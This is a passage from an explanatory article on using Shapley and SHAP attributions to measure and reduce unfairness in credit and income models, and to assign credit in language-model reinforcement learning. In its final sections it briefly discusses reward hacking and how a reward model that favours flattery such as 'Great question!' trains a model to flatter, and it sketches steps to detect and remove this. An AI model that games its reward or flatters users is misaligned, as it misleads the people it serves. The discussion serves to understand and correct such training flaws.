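The sum is a gap in average predicted probability. Begley and colleagues call it the expected demographic parity difference because it equals the expected gap in decisions if the model approves each person at random with a probability equal to their score, such as 60% for a score of 0.6. Most lenders use a cut-off instead. In the income example, the original gap in average score is 0.40, but with a cut-off of 0.5 the gap in decisions is 0.75.

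The guarantee also covers only the fairness measure that the developers chose. For equal opportunity, they would compute the values only for people whose true outcome is favourable. For conditional demographic parity, they would compare men and women who have the same value of a feature that the developers consider a legitimate reason for a difference. If they chose relationship as that feature, the retraining in the income example would count as a complete success, because the gap between men and women among people who are not husbands fell from 0.10 to zero.

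The choice of measure can change which features look responsible. In Begley and colleagues' original model, marital status was a major source of the demographic parity difference. *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) used the same dataset but divided the equal opportunity difference among the features, for a classifier that used only age, education, working hours and marital status. That classifier correctly identified high earners 24 percentage points more often among men than among women. Age contributed about 22 points, working hours 14 and education 3, while marital status reduced the gap by 15. The two studies also trained different models and treated missing features differently, so the measure may not explain the whole contrast. But a developer who neutralised marital status because of the first result might widen the equal opportunity gap in the second model.

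The group labels must also be correct. If 10% of the men and 10% of the women in the income example are recorded as the wrong sex, the measured gap falls from 0.40 to 0.32, even though the model's predictions haven't changed. The data must resemble the people the model will be used on and include enough of each group. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues had 2,862 male high earners in their test data but only 501 female ones, which made their estimate for women much less certain.

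Finally, SHAP values don't explain why a gap exists. In a simulation in SHAP's documentation, women and men default on loans equally often, but the records miss some of the women's defaults. None of the model's four inputs is related to sex, so the model cannot learn this error, and there is no gap. A gap appears when the model also receives a shopping score that correlates with sex, and SHAP attributes the whole gap to that score even though the score is accurate. When sex is added as an input, SHAP attributes the gap to sex instead. This is Begley and colleagues' experiment in reverse, and it suggests that developers may learn something from a trial model that includes sex as an input, even if they would never use that model for real decisions.

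All of these methods require running the model on altered inputs, which may be impossible when a person makes the final decision. For such cases, *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (2022) proposes using statistical association to divide the gap among the features.

### Training a correction to the existing model

To reduce the gap, Begley and colleagues left the original model f unchanged and trained a second model δ to correct it:

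$$f_{\text{fair}}(x)=f(x)+\delta(x).$$

They adjusted the score on the log-odds scale to keep it between 0 and 1. For example, lowering the log-odds by 1 turns a score of 0.60 into 0.36, so δ is −0.24.

They learned δ with existing fairness methods. In the adversarial method, a second network predicts a person's sex from the corrected score, and the correction is trained to make that prediction harder while keeping the income predictions accurate. The reductions method turns the fairness requirement into a series of ordinary classification problems in which some errors count more than others.

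The Shapley formula is linear in the payoff, so a feature's Shapley value in the corrected model is its Shapley value in the original plus its Shapley value in the correction. If the correction in the income example is 0.20 − 0.25M − 0.20H, the corrected score is 0.30 − 0.15M + 0.20H.

| Fairness Shapley value | Original | Correction | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.10 | −0.25 | −0.15 |
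| Husband | 0.30 | −0.15 | 0.15 |
| Sum (gap in average score) | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0 |

The corrected model still gives husbands a higher score than other men. It closes the gap by lowering all men's scores.

Similarly, in the corrected Adult network, sex and relationship almost exactly offset the effects of marital status and the other features. An auditor who required zero attribution for sex would therefore accept the network with a gap of 0.184 and reject the corrected network, which had closed the gap.

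That auditor might be legally right, because the law often forbids using race or gender in a decision, as Grabowicz and colleagues note. Begley and colleagues' correction can work without sex as an input if the training method allows it. Mougan and colleagues, who compare attributions between groups, would also object to the corrected network because it balances one feature against another. They prove that requiring the attributions themselves to have the same distribution in both groups is stricter than requiring demographic parity.

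Begley and colleagues also divided the network's accuracy among its features in the same way. Marital status contributed more to the original network's accuracy than any other feature, so reducing its influence was likely to lower accuracy. The corrected network lost some of the accuracy that came from sex, marital status and relationship, and those three features accounted for most of the reduction in the gap. This comparison can help developers decide whether to keep a feature, although it doesn't determine how much accuracy they should give up.

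### The price in accuracy

The table shows the highest test accuracy that Begley and colleagues found among models whose demographic parity difference was below a given limit. The groups compared are men and women in Adult, and Black and white defendants in COMPAS.

| Data and method | Trained as | Gap up to 0.10 | Gap up to 0.04 | Gap up to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, reductions | New model | 84.71% | 83.82% | 83.29% |
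| Adult, reductions | Correction | 84.69% | 83.82% | 83.23% |
| Adult, adversarial | New model | 84.65% | 83.58% | 83.15% |
| Adult, adversarial | Correction | 84.74% | 83.61% | 82.99% |
| COMPAS, reductions | New model | 74.05% | 73.67% | 73.11% |
| COMPAS, reductions | Correction | 74.24% | 73.86% | 72.73% |
| COMPAS, adversarial | New model | 75.19% | 74.62% | 74.15% |
| COMPAS, adversarial | Correction | 74.24% | 73.30% | 73.20% |

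Tightening the limit from 0.10 to 0.01 lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 1.8 percentage points. On Adult, a corrected model was about as accurate as a new one. On COMPAS, the adversarially corrected model was about a percentage point less accurate, a difference of only 10 to 14 people in a test set of roughly 1,050. All the figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best models using the same test data on which they report accuracy.

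Corrections had a clearer advantage when the researchers required equalised odds, which means both groups have the same rates of true positives and false positives. With a limit of 0.01 on Adult, new models trained with the adversarial method reached only 75.43% accuracy because they gave everyone the same prediction. The best correction reached 83.53%. Begley and colleagues explain that a correction starts from an already accurate model and stays close to it.

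*General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (Eberhard, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on accuracy because it averages over 50 repetitions instead of reporting the best result. It compares a similar correction with a new adversarially trained model on three datasets. Both nearly equalised the two groups' rates of favourable predictions, and their accuracy differed by less than 0.1 points. On Adult, the uncorrected model predicted a high income for no women, and the correction lowered accuracy from 80.4% to 78.0%.

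Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2023), in *FRAPPÉ*, prove that for a family of simple models the two approaches are equivalent. The reason is easiest to see in linear regression. Let ŷ be the predictions of the model with the smallest squared error. For any other linear model with predictions u,

$$\lVert y-u\rVert^2=\lVert y-\hat y\rVert^2+\lVert \hat y-u\rVert^2 .$$

The first term on the right is fixed, so minimising the error plus a fairness penalty gives the same model as minimising the distance from the original predictions plus that penalty.

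The proof does not cover neural networks, but Ţifrea and colleagues found nearly the same balance of fairness and error for them in experiments. Trying a range of penalty strengths on Adult was also faster, taking 12 minutes instead of 85, including the time to train the original model. Their correction did not require anyone's sex as an input when making a prediction. Among people of the same sex, it still varied with marital status and relationship, so it used the proxies to reduce the gap.

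### Choosing a test that training did not target

In Begley and colleagues' first experiment, switching a person's sex did not change the retrained network's prediction. This behavioural test was weak evidence of fairness because the penalty had trained the network to pass it. The demographic parity difference was more informative because the penalty did not target it. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* cites other studies that also found models whose attributions show no problem while their behaviour is unchanged.

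Training the corrected models reduced the demographic parity difference directly, and the fairness Shapley values were used only to explain the result. A small gap on new data is evidence that the training worked, and may be enough for someone who wants only demographic parity, but it is little evidence about other kinds of unequal treatment. Begley and colleagues report demographic parity only for the models they trained for it, and equalised odds only for the models they trained for equalised odds.

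Closing a gap on one fairness measure can open a gap on another. Suppose 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women would repay a loan, and a lender approves exactly those people. If a correction makes it approve 30 people from each group instead, the demographic parity difference falls to zero. But the lender now refuses at least 10 men who would repay. If it approves 30 of the 40 men and all 20 of the women who would repay, the equal opportunity difference goes from zero to −0.25.

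As with the Experian penalty, men and women can have equal average scores but different selection rates at a particular cut-off. The corrected income model gives husbands 0.35, women 0.30 and other men 0.15. A cut-off of 0.33 selects the husbands, who are three quarters of the men, and no women, although the model's fairness Shapley values sum to zero.

After Amri-Jouidel and colleagues corrected their classifier for equalised odds, the equal opportunity difference fell from 24 percentage points to about 2, and none of the four features made a statistically significant contribution to the remaining difference. We can work out from their figures that the share of female high earners the classifier recognised rose from about 60% to 66%, while the share for men fell from about 84% to 69%. Most of the reduction therefore came from the classifier getting worse at recognising male high earners,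 which neither the remaining difference nor the feature contributions show.

A lender that trains a correction for demographic parity could therefore measure approval rates at its actual cut-off, the equal opportunity difference, and the default rate among approved customers in each group. It should choose these tests before training and run them on applicants whose data was not used to fit or select the correction.

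## Editing the training data where SHAP locates unfairness

Begley and colleagues changed the training loss or added a correction to a finished model. Developers can also edit the training data. Zhu, Bian and You (2026), in *FairSHAP*, use Shapley values to choose which entries to edit. Their software looks for entries that make a model's score depend more on a person's sex or race, replaces them with entries from a similar person in the other group, and retrains the model on the edited table. (A method with almost the same name, FairShap, by Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver (2024), in *Towards Algorithmic Fairness by Means of Instance-Level Data Re-weighting*, uses Shapley values to weight whole training examples.)

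### Switching one attribute

FairSHAP tries to reduce a quantity called discriminative risk. For a person whose other features are x, and with sex as the protected attribute, it is

$$\text{DR}(x)=\bigl|f(x,\text{man})-f(x,\text{woman})\bigr|.$$

Discriminative risk is how much the model's score changes when we switch a person's recorded sex and nothing else. If an applicant scores 0.58 as a man and would score 0.52 as a woman, the discriminative risk is 0.06. Averaging over many people gives a figure for the whole model.

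Bian (2023), in *Improving Fairness with Ensemble Combination*, had defined the measure on decisions instead of scores. A person counts as 1 if the switch changes the decision and 0 if it doesn't, so with a cut-off of 0.5 the applicant above would count as 0. Bian describes a value of zero as necessary but not sufficient for a fair model. Whether zero is necessary is debatable, because the corrected income model in the last section used sex to close a gap that the proxies had caused.

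### One row through the algorithm

The developers first train an ordinary model. The software then works as follows:

1. It splits the training data into two groups by the protected attribute.
2. It matches each person with the most similar person in the other group who has the same label.
3. It computes Shapley values for the person's features. The payoff v(S) is the discriminative risk of a mixed row that takes the features in S from the person and the rest from the match.
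4. It replaces every entry whose Shapley value is at least 0.05 with the match's entry.
5. It does this for both groups, puts them back together and retrains the model.

Here is an invented row. A lender's model gives the score

$$0.3+0.1J+0.1H+0.1S+M(0.02+0.12J+0.02H+0.04JH),$$

where J is 1 for a skilled job, H for owning a home, S for having savings and M for being a man. The bracket is the discriminative risk. A man with a skilled job, a home and savings repaid his loan. His match is a woman who also repaid but has none of the three.

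The man's discriminative risk is 0.20 and the match's is 0.02, so the Shapley values sum to 0.18. Using the man's job in the mixed row adds 0.12 if the row doesn't yet include his home and 0.16 if it does. Using his home adds 0.02 if the row doesn't yet include his job and 0.06 if it does. Using his savings never changes the risk, because savings affect the model's output equally for men and women.

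| Feature | Man | Match | Shapley value | Edited row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled job | Yes | No | 0.14 | No |
| Owns home | Yes | No | 0.04 | Yes |
| Savings | Yes | No | 0 | Yes |

Only the job passes the threshold. The edited row describes a man with an unskilled job, a home and savings, who repaid. The payoff already compares both values of the protected attribute, so that attribute always gets a Shapley value of zero here and his sex stays the same.

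Under the original model, the edited row has a discriminative risk of 0.04. Subtracting the job's Shapley value from 0.20 gives a predicted risk of 0.06. Zhu and colleagues call the difference an interaction residual, and prove that it shrinks with the square of the distance between a person and the match. The proof assumes that the score changes smoothly. The boosted trees in their main experiments produce scores that change in jumps, so the proof does not strictly apply to them.

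A bigger limitation is that this theorem is about the old model and the edited rows, whereas the developers care about the new model and real applicants. In the example, the edited data contain one fewer man with a skilled job who repaid, which pushes the new model slightly away from favouring such men. But if the man had defaulted and his match had the same features as before, the software would have made the same edit. The data would then contain one fewer man with a skilled job who defaulted, which would push the new model the other way, so only an experiment can show whether retraining helps.

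The method can also miss an obvious fault. Suppose a model adds 0.1 to every man's score, as the original income model in the last section did. The discriminative risk is then 0.1 for every possible row. Mixing two rows never changes it, so all the Shapley values are zero and the software edits nothing.

### Results on five datasets

Zhu and colleagues trained XGBoost models on five datasets and averaged the results over five train-test splits of each. The datasets were Adult, COMPAS, German Credit (1,000 loans from the 1970s), Default Credit (credit card customers) and Census Income (also census records, but with many more features than Adult). They edited only the training data, so the models were tested on unedited records.

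The table gives each figure before and after the repair. The *predictive parity gap* is the difference between two groups in how often a favourable prediction is correct.

| Data and attribute | Discriminative risk | Demographic parity difference | Equal opportunity difference | Predictive parity gap | Entries changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, sex | 0.0785 → 0.0243 | 0.0512 → 0.0301 | 0.1287 → 0.1126 | 0.1341 → 0.1852 | 1.56% |
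| COMPAS, sex | 0.0883 → 0.0629 | 0.1548 → 0.1326 | 0.1243 → 0.0985 | 0.0492 → 0.0452 | 1.13% |
| COMPAS, race | 0.0827 → 0.0553 | 0.1968 → 0.1861 | 0.1776 → 0.1729 | 0.0487 → 0.0590 | 1.42% |
| Adult, sex | 0.0315 → 0.0273 | 0.1805 → 0.1558 | 0.0735 → 0.0393 | 0.0275 → 0.0474 | 0.12% |
| Census Income, sex | 0.0767 → 0.0732 | 0.0012 → 0.0008 | 0.0012 → 0.0006 | 0.0796 → 0.0794 | 0.03% |
| Default Credit, sex | 0.0226 → 0.0214 | 0.0335 → 0.0306 | 0.0348 → 0.0216 | 0.0269 → 0.0289 | 0.04% |

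Discriminative risk fell on every dataset, by 69% on German Credit but by only about 5% on Census Income and Default Credit. Accuracy never changed by more than 0.9 percentage points. The software changed very few entries on the larger datasets, probably partly because of the threshold. The average discriminative risk on Adult was only 0.03, so few people can have had a single feature that contributed as much as 0.05 to their risk.

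The most convincing improvement in a group measure is on Adult, where the demographic parity difference fell by 0.025, with standard deviations across the five splits of 0.007 before the repair and 0.013 after it. Most of the gap remains, however. On German Credit the same measure fell by 0.021 with a standard deviation of 0.035, which could easily be chance when each test set has only 200 people. On Census Income both group gaps were about a tenth of a percentage point to begin with, so there was almost nothing to repair.

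The predictive parity gap widened in four of the six rows, including German Credit and Adult. These changes are also within the variation between splits. Still, this table gives no reason to use the method to a lender that cares whether the men and women it approves are equally likely to repay.

Another problem with the largest gain in the table, the fall from 0.0785 to 0.0243, is that it reveals little about how the model treats women. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), the version of the data that Zhu and colleagues cite, records sex and marital status in a single variable. Single men and women who are not single share a code, so nobody can recover a person's sex from it. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data that fairness researchers use, calls experiments that extract sex from German Credit "noisy at best". The fall does show that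 the software can make a model less sensitive to a chosen column.

The results also depend on the model and on how the Shapley values are estimated. Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment on German Credit with a support vector machine, and discriminative risk fell only from 0.0368 to 0.0306, while the equal opportunity difference rose from 0.0929 to 0.1138. With XGBoost, they compared three ways of estimating the Shapley values. All three brought discriminative risk on German Credit to between 0.024 and 0.027, but the equal opportunity difference fell from 0.129 to 0.113 with one and rose to 0.169 with another. KernelSHAP, which they used for the main results, was the fastest, taking 19 seconds compared with 42 and 224 for the others.

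### How much the Shapley values add

Copying entries from a similar person in the other group might reduce unfairness no matter which entries are copied. Zhu and colleagues tested this by matching people in the same way but choosing the entries at random. The table's share column gives the fraction of FairSHAP's reduction in discriminative risk that the random choice also achieved.

| Data and attribute | Discriminative risk, random choice | Discriminative risk, FairSHAP | Share | Demographic parity difference, random choice | Demographic parity difference, FairSHAP |
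|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, sex | 0.0640 | 0.0243 | 27% | 0.0708 | 0.0301 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.0721 | 0.0629 | 64% | 0.1537 | 0.1326 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.0711 | 0.0553 | 42% | 0.1837 | 0.1861 |
| Adult, sex | 0.0278 | 0.0273 | 88% | 0.1816 | 0.1558 |
| Census Income, sex | 0.0744 | 0.0732 | 66% | 0.0010 | 0.0008 |
| Default Credit, sex | 0.0217 | 0.0214 | 75% | 0.0331 | 0.0306 |

The Shapley values clearly helped on German Credit. In the other rows, matching alone accounts for two fifths to nine tenths of the reduction in discriminative risk.

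Adult is the odd case because using the Shapley values accounted for all of the improvement in the demographic parity difference but almost none of the reduction in discriminative risk, the quantity they divide up. This is FairSHAP's best result on a group measure, and it doesn't fit the explanation that FairSHAP narrows the group gap by lowering discriminative risk. Something else about the chosen entries must matter, but the experiment doesn't show what.

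In a second test, the software replaced random entries with values from random rows, without any matching. The measures mostly stayed near their starting points. On German Credit, however, the equal opportunity difference fell from 0.1287 to 0.0972, a larger improvement than FairSHAP's. There is no reason to expect random replacement to make a model fairer, so this drop gives some idea of how much the figures for that dataset vary by chance.

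Zhu and colleagues suspect that the Shapley values help less on large datasets because of how the team encoded categories. A feature such as occupation becomes one yes-or-no column for each possible job, and with so many columns the estimates get worse. The encoding might also produce a person with two occupations or none if the software edits one column at a time.

### Whether a lower individual measure guarantees a smaller gap

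Zhu and colleagues prove that discriminative risk limits the gap in average score between two groups:

$$|\bar s_{\text{men}}-\bar s_{\text{women}}|\;\le\;\min(\text{DR}_{\text{men}},\text{DR}_{\text{women}})+\text{TV}.$$

The first term on the right is the smaller of the two groups' average discriminative risks. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the groups differ in their other features. It is the largest difference between the groups in the share of people who fit any one description, such as "is a husband".

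This holds because scoring all the men as if they were women changes the men's average by at most their average discriminative risk. The model then applies the same rule to both groups, so for scores between 0 and 1 the remaining difference between their averages can't exceed TV. The same argument works starting from the women, so the smaller of the two limits applies.

If men and women had identical distributions of the other features, TV would be zero and a discriminative risk of zero would guarantee equal average scores. In the income example, three quarters of the men are husbands and none of the women are, so TV is 0.75. The original model has a discriminative risk of 0.10, so the gap between average scores can be at most 0.85, and the actual gap is 0.40. The retrained model ignores sex, which lowers the limit to 0.75, and its actual gap is 0.36.

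Lowering the upper limit on the gap between men's and women's average scores doesn't guarantee that the gap shrinks. Suppose instead that the score is 0.3 + 0.4H − 0.2M, where H is 1 for husbands, M is 1 for men, and each is 0 otherwise. Men average 0.40 and women 0.30. Removing the sex term cuts discriminative risk from 0.2 to zero and lowers the limit from 0.95 to 0.75, but it also raises men's average to 0.60, so the gap triples from 0.10 to 0.30.

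Two rival methods that Zhu and colleagues tested show the same thing on real data. CorrelationRemover subtracts from each of the other features the part that the protected attribute predicts linearly. DisparateImpactRemover shifts feature values so that the groups' distributions look more alike.

| Data and method | Discriminative risk | Demographic parity difference |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit, sex, CorrelationRemover | 0.0785 → 0.0028 | 0.0512 → 0.0844 |
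| Adult, sex, CorrelationRemover | 0.0315 → 0 | 0.1805 → 0.1824 |
| Adult, sex, DisparateImpactRemover | 0.0315 → 0.0499 | 0.1805 → 0.1607 |
| COMPAS, sex, DisparateImpactRemover | 0.0883 → 0.1150 | 0.1548 → 0.1155 |

In every row, the two measures moved in opposite directions or one of them hardly moved. DisparateImpactRemover also left a smaller demographic parity difference on COMPAS than FairSHAP did, for both sex and race. FairSHAP's practical advantage is that it changes only the training data, and in most cases it changes fewer entries than DisparateImpactRemover or CorrelationRemover. A lender would have to apply either of those methods to each new applicant's data as well. CorrelationRemover altered more than 90% of the training entries on every dataset.

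### Deleting the protected column

If only discriminative risk mattered, the developers could delete the protected attribute and retrain. A model that never receives a person's sex gives the same score whichever sex is on record, so its discriminative risk is zero. FairSHAP keeps the attribute and did not reduce discriminative risk to zero on any dataset.

Deletion does not reliably close group gaps, though. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) tested it on four policy problems. Deletion made the models somewhat fairer in choosing school projects to fund and in predicting student outcomes, but disparities remained in both, and the student outcome predictions became moderately less precise. It had no effect on a housing safety model. In a model for inmates' mental health, removing race made the results slightly less fair on average.

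Proxies explain why a gap can survive deletion, but not why it might grow. One possibility is that the same feature means different things in different groups, and a model given the group as an input can adjust for this. Suppose a short credit history predicts default among people born in a country but not among recent immigrants, who have had no time to build a longer one. A model without the immigration column has to treat both groups alike, so it will refuse immigrants who would repay. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) also notes that group membership can carry useful information. It describes a stricter version of deletion that drops every feature strongly correlated with the group, but this would discard even more useful information.

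Developers who consider FairSHAP should therefore try deleting the attribute first, because this takes one line of code and shows how much of the unfairness comes from using the attribute directly. If the law forbids any use of the attribute, they can't use a model that still takes it as an input.

### Weighting examples to improve accuracy

SHAP values can also be used to weight training examples. SHAPEnforce did this to narrow a gap between groups. *Utilizing Explainable AI for improving the Performance of Neural Networks* (Sun, Servadei and colleagues, 2022) did it only to make a network more accurate. The network counted zero to eight people in an office from radar data. After training on about 1.5 million radar frames, it counted correctly in 65.8% of the test frames.

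They then retrained it ten times. Before each round, they recorded new frames and kept about 15,000 that the original network had counted wrongly. For each of these, they computed one SHAP map for the network's wrong answer and another for the right one. The difference between the maps set the frame's extra weight:

$$w=1+\sum_p\bigl(\hat\phi_p-\phi_p\bigr).$$

Here φ̂ₚ is the SHAP value of pixel p for the wrong answer and φₚ is its value for the right one. The original frames kept a weight of 1. A second version averages the difference over only the pixels that favoured the wrong answer. After the last round, networks trained with SHAP weights were about 3 percentage points more accurate than networks trained on the same frames with equal weights.

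Sun and colleagues also ran four rounds on CIFAR-10, starting from a network with 73.3% accuracy. One comparison used no SHAP values and based the extra weight on the network's probability for the wrong answer minus its probability for the right one.

| Weight of the added examples | Accuracy after four rounds |
|---|---|
| Equal | 79.0% |
| Difference in probabilities | 79.0% |
| SHAP, all pixels | 81.9% |
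| SHAP, pixels favouring the wrong answer | 81.9% |

This gain is hard to explain. Because of local accuracy, the sum over all pixels equals the difference between two outputs, adjusted for their averages, so it does not depend on which pixels mattered. If the outputs are probabilities and the averages are equal, the weight is the same as the one in the second row, which brought no improvement.

Perhaps the SHAP values described the network's raw outputs, which vary more widely than probabilities, so the misclassified images simply got larger weights. A control that gave all the misclassified images the same large weight would have tested this. But the version in the last row, which averages over pixels and should usually produce much smaller weights, did equally well. The accuracy is also low for this dataset, on which Erion and colleagues' ordinary networks reached 93%. A better-trained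 network might gain less.

Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP-based explanations to improve classification systems*, instead gave SHAP values to a CIFAR-10 classifier as an additional input. Accuracy rose from 97.15% to 98.64% when the classifier received the SHAP map for the correct answer. But choosing that map requires knowing the correct answer, so the map can reveal it to the classifier. Accuracy was 97.06% with the map for the network's own best guess, and 97.21% with an average of the maps for all ten answers, weighted by the network's scores.

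## Shapley attributions in language-model training

Sun and colleagues used SHAP values to decide how much weight to give each training example. Researchers who train language models have used Shapley values to divide credit among the parts of a single answer.

### One score for a whole answer

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To train it by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first ask people which of two answers they prefer, then use these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to score answers. The language model then answers many prompts, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the original model. Without it, training can end in *reward hacking*, where the scores rise but the answers don't get better.

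The reward model scores an answer only when it is complete. If a 200-token answer scores 8, the score doesn't show which tokens earned it, so a useful sentence gets the same credit as a pointless one. These errors average out over enough answers, because useful sentences appear more often in high-scoring answers, but learning is slow and unstable.

### Dividing the score among spans

*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides each score among the parts of the answer to give the model more guidance. The players are spans of text, which can be tokens, phrases or sentences. The payoff v(S) is the reward model's score for the answer with every span outside S replaced by blanks. An empty answer counts as zero.

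Suppose someone asks how to remove a wine stain, and the model writes: "Great question! Blot it with cold water. Then cover it with salt." The whole answer scores 8. The praise always adds 2. The water sentence adds 3 without the salt sentence and 6 with it. The salt sentence adds 3 if the water sentence is there and nothing otherwise. Water comes before salt in half of the possible orders, so its Shapley value is (3 + 6)/2 = 4.5. The value for salt is (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5, and the value for the praise is 2.

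The software pays each share when the model finishes the span. Cao and colleagues also let developers keep part of the original score at the end, so the reward at token t is

$$R_t=R_t^{\text{KL}}+\alpha\,\phi_t+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb 1[t=T]\,r .$$

The first term is the penalty for moving away from the original model. If a span ends at token t, φₜ is that span's share; otherwise φₜ is zero. The whole score is r, and T is the last token. Cao and colleagues set α to 0.8 in two tasks and to 1 in the third.

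| Span | Ordinary reward | Shares only (α = 1) | Mixed (α = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great question! | 0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Blot it with cold water. | 0 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Then cover it with salt. | 8 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Total | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Reinforcement learning credits a token with the rewards that arrive after it. With the ordinary reward, the salt sentence gets credit for all 8 points. If the reward consists only of the shares, it gets credit for 1.5. The praise still gets credit for all 8 points because they all arrive after it, so dividing the score helps less there. PPO, the training algorithm used here, also subtracts a learned prediction of the reward still to come, so a span's credit depends on whether it did better than expected.

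### Making the calculation affordable

The reward model would have to score every possible group of spans. The summaries in one experiment were 53 tokens long, so treating each token as a span would give about nine quadrillion groups. Cao and colleagues therefore used a grammar parser to join tokens into phrases, and they suggest using whole sentences as spans for longer answers.

They also replaced Shapley values with Owen values, which average only over the orders in which related spans enter together. The number of scores then grows with the square of the number of spans, to roughly 2,800 for 53 tokens. Owen values can differ from Shapley values, although *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025), which also divides rewards among tokens, states that the two are provably equal. For example, if three spans earn 12 points together and nothing otherwise, each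 has a Shapley value of 4, but if the second and third spans form a group, the Owen values are 6, 3 and 3.

### Three tasks

Cao and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to continue film reviews positively, Pythia-1B to summarise Reddit posts, and OpenLLaMA-7B to follow instructions. They compared SCAR with ordinary training, with spreading the score evenly over all tokens, and with attention-based credit (ABC), which divides the score according to how strongly the reward model's last layer attends to each token. The table gives the average reward on test prompts over five runs. Some of the ABC figures come from *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025), which describes the same experiments.

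| Task | One score at the end | Spread evenly | ABC | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 8.48 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 2.85 | 4.35 |
| Instructions | 6.93 | 6.17 | 6.59 | 7.31 |

Spreading the score evenly also gives rewards earlier, but it made the instruction model worse, so earlier rewards alone do not explain the gains. In one film review, SCAR gave the words "disturbing to sit through" a total of −3.2 and "moving" +4.0. ABC, which cannot give negative shares, assigned much of the credit to the final full stop.

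These rewards come from the reward model used in training, so they measure how well training raised the reward, not whether the answers are good. Cao and colleagues also had other language models compare the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred SCAR's summaries to those from ordinary training 61.2% of the time and to ABC's 60.3% of the time. For instructions, GPT-4 Turbo preferred SCAR's answers to the same two alternatives 56.3% and 54.9% of the time, respectively. These preferences are better evidence of quality than the rewards because the judges had no part in the training, but they are not human judgements.

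The calculation takes a lot of computing time when each token is a player. On the summaries, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU hours with tokens and seven with phrases, and the results were similar. For the same computing time, SCAR with phrases reached a higher reward than ABC, but SCAR with tokens did not. Cao and colleagues based these comparisons on one run of each method.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes RED, another way of dividing the score that takes little compute. RED estimates each token's contribution by a linear regression on the reward model's internal states. Cao and colleagues did not compare SCAR with RED.

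### Sharing a reward among candidate answers

Sometimes a user wants several suggestions but needs only one to be good. *ShapE-GRPO* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studies models that write all the suggestions in one response and receive a reward equal to the value of the best one. GRPO, a common training method that reinforces responses scoring above the average for their prompt, gives every suggestion in a response the same reward, so poor suggestions benefit from a good one in the same response.

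Suppose a user rates three suggestions 5, 4 and 3, so the set earns 5. Any of the three could have supplied the first 3 points, so each gets 1. Only the best two could have supplied the fourth point, so they get half each, and the best suggestion gets the fifth point alone. The Shapley values are 2.5, 1.5 and 1. For K suggestions sorted from best to worst, with ratings R, the formula is

$$\phi_{(j)}=\sum_{k=j}^{K}\frac{R_{(k)}-R_{(k+1)}}{k},\qquad R_{(K+1)}=0 .$$

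ShapE-GRPO multiplies these values by K to keep the average reward the same, so the three suggestions get 7.5, 4.5 and 3 instead of 5 each. The formula is exact and needs only the individual ratings, so it avoids the compute-heavy scoring of groups that SCAR requires.

Ai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an openly available model, on four tasks. One comparison, "winner takes all", rewarded only the best suggestion.

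| Task | Before training | GRPO | Winner takes all | ShapE-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of papers (0 to 1) | 0.654 | 0.658 | 0.642 | 0.672 |
| Code (share of problems solved) | 0.398 | 0.465 | 0.418 | 0.510 |
| Films, with viewing history (rating out of 5) | 2.872 | 3.710 | 3.550 | 4.141 |
| Films, without history (rating out of 5) | 3.395 | 3.627 | 2.497 | 3.821 |

The code result is the easiest to interpret, because a problem counts as solved only if at least one suggestion passes the tests. Rewarding only the best suggestion did worse than GRPO on every task, so a good second suggestion seems to deserve some credit. On the film task with viewing histories, ShapE-GRPO stopped improving after about 160 steps, compared with 240 for GRPO.

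### Why dividing a reward does not correct it

Cao et al. and Ai et al. wanted to train models more efficiently, and neither team had identified an unwanted behaviour to remove. In the wine example, a developer might object to the praise, which adds 2 points but doesn't help remove the stain. By local accuracy, the shares add up to the original score, which is 8 with the praise and 6 without it, so training on the shares still favours the praise. The model might even learn the habit sooner, because it receives the 2 points immediately after "Great question!"

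Cao and colleagues prove this property and present it as an advantage. Every complete answer earns the same total reward under SCAR as before, so the model that is best under the original reward is also best under SCAR. This helps if the reward model is right, but if the reward model scores flattery too highly, the best model under SCAR will also flatter.

The shares could still be the first step of a repair:

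1. Developers compute the shares for many answers and look for kinds of span that earn more than expected.
2. Someone decides which of these spans should not earn a reward.
3. The developers delete those spans from new answers and score the answers again, to confirm that the reward model really favours them.
4. They collect comparisons in which people prefer the answer without the praise, and retrain the reward model on them.
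5. They retrain the language model, count how often it flatters users, and ask people whether its answers are still as useful.

A quicker version of step 4 would subtract the unwanted share from the reward. The wine answer would then score 6 with or without the praise, so training would not favour either version. This works here because the praise adds 2 regardless of the rest of the answer. If its effect depended on the other spans, subtracting its Shapley value would not always cancel it.

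No published study seems to have carried out all five steps using Shapley values for the words of an answer. Even the first step is difficult when answers are long.

### Removing words from long texts

Even Owen values need about 400 scores for an answer of 20 sentences and 250,000 for one of 500 tokens. The prompts in Ai and colleagues' film task averaged about 15,000 tokens, and a prompt of that length would require more than 200 million scores. During training, the developers would also have to repeat the calculation for every new answer.

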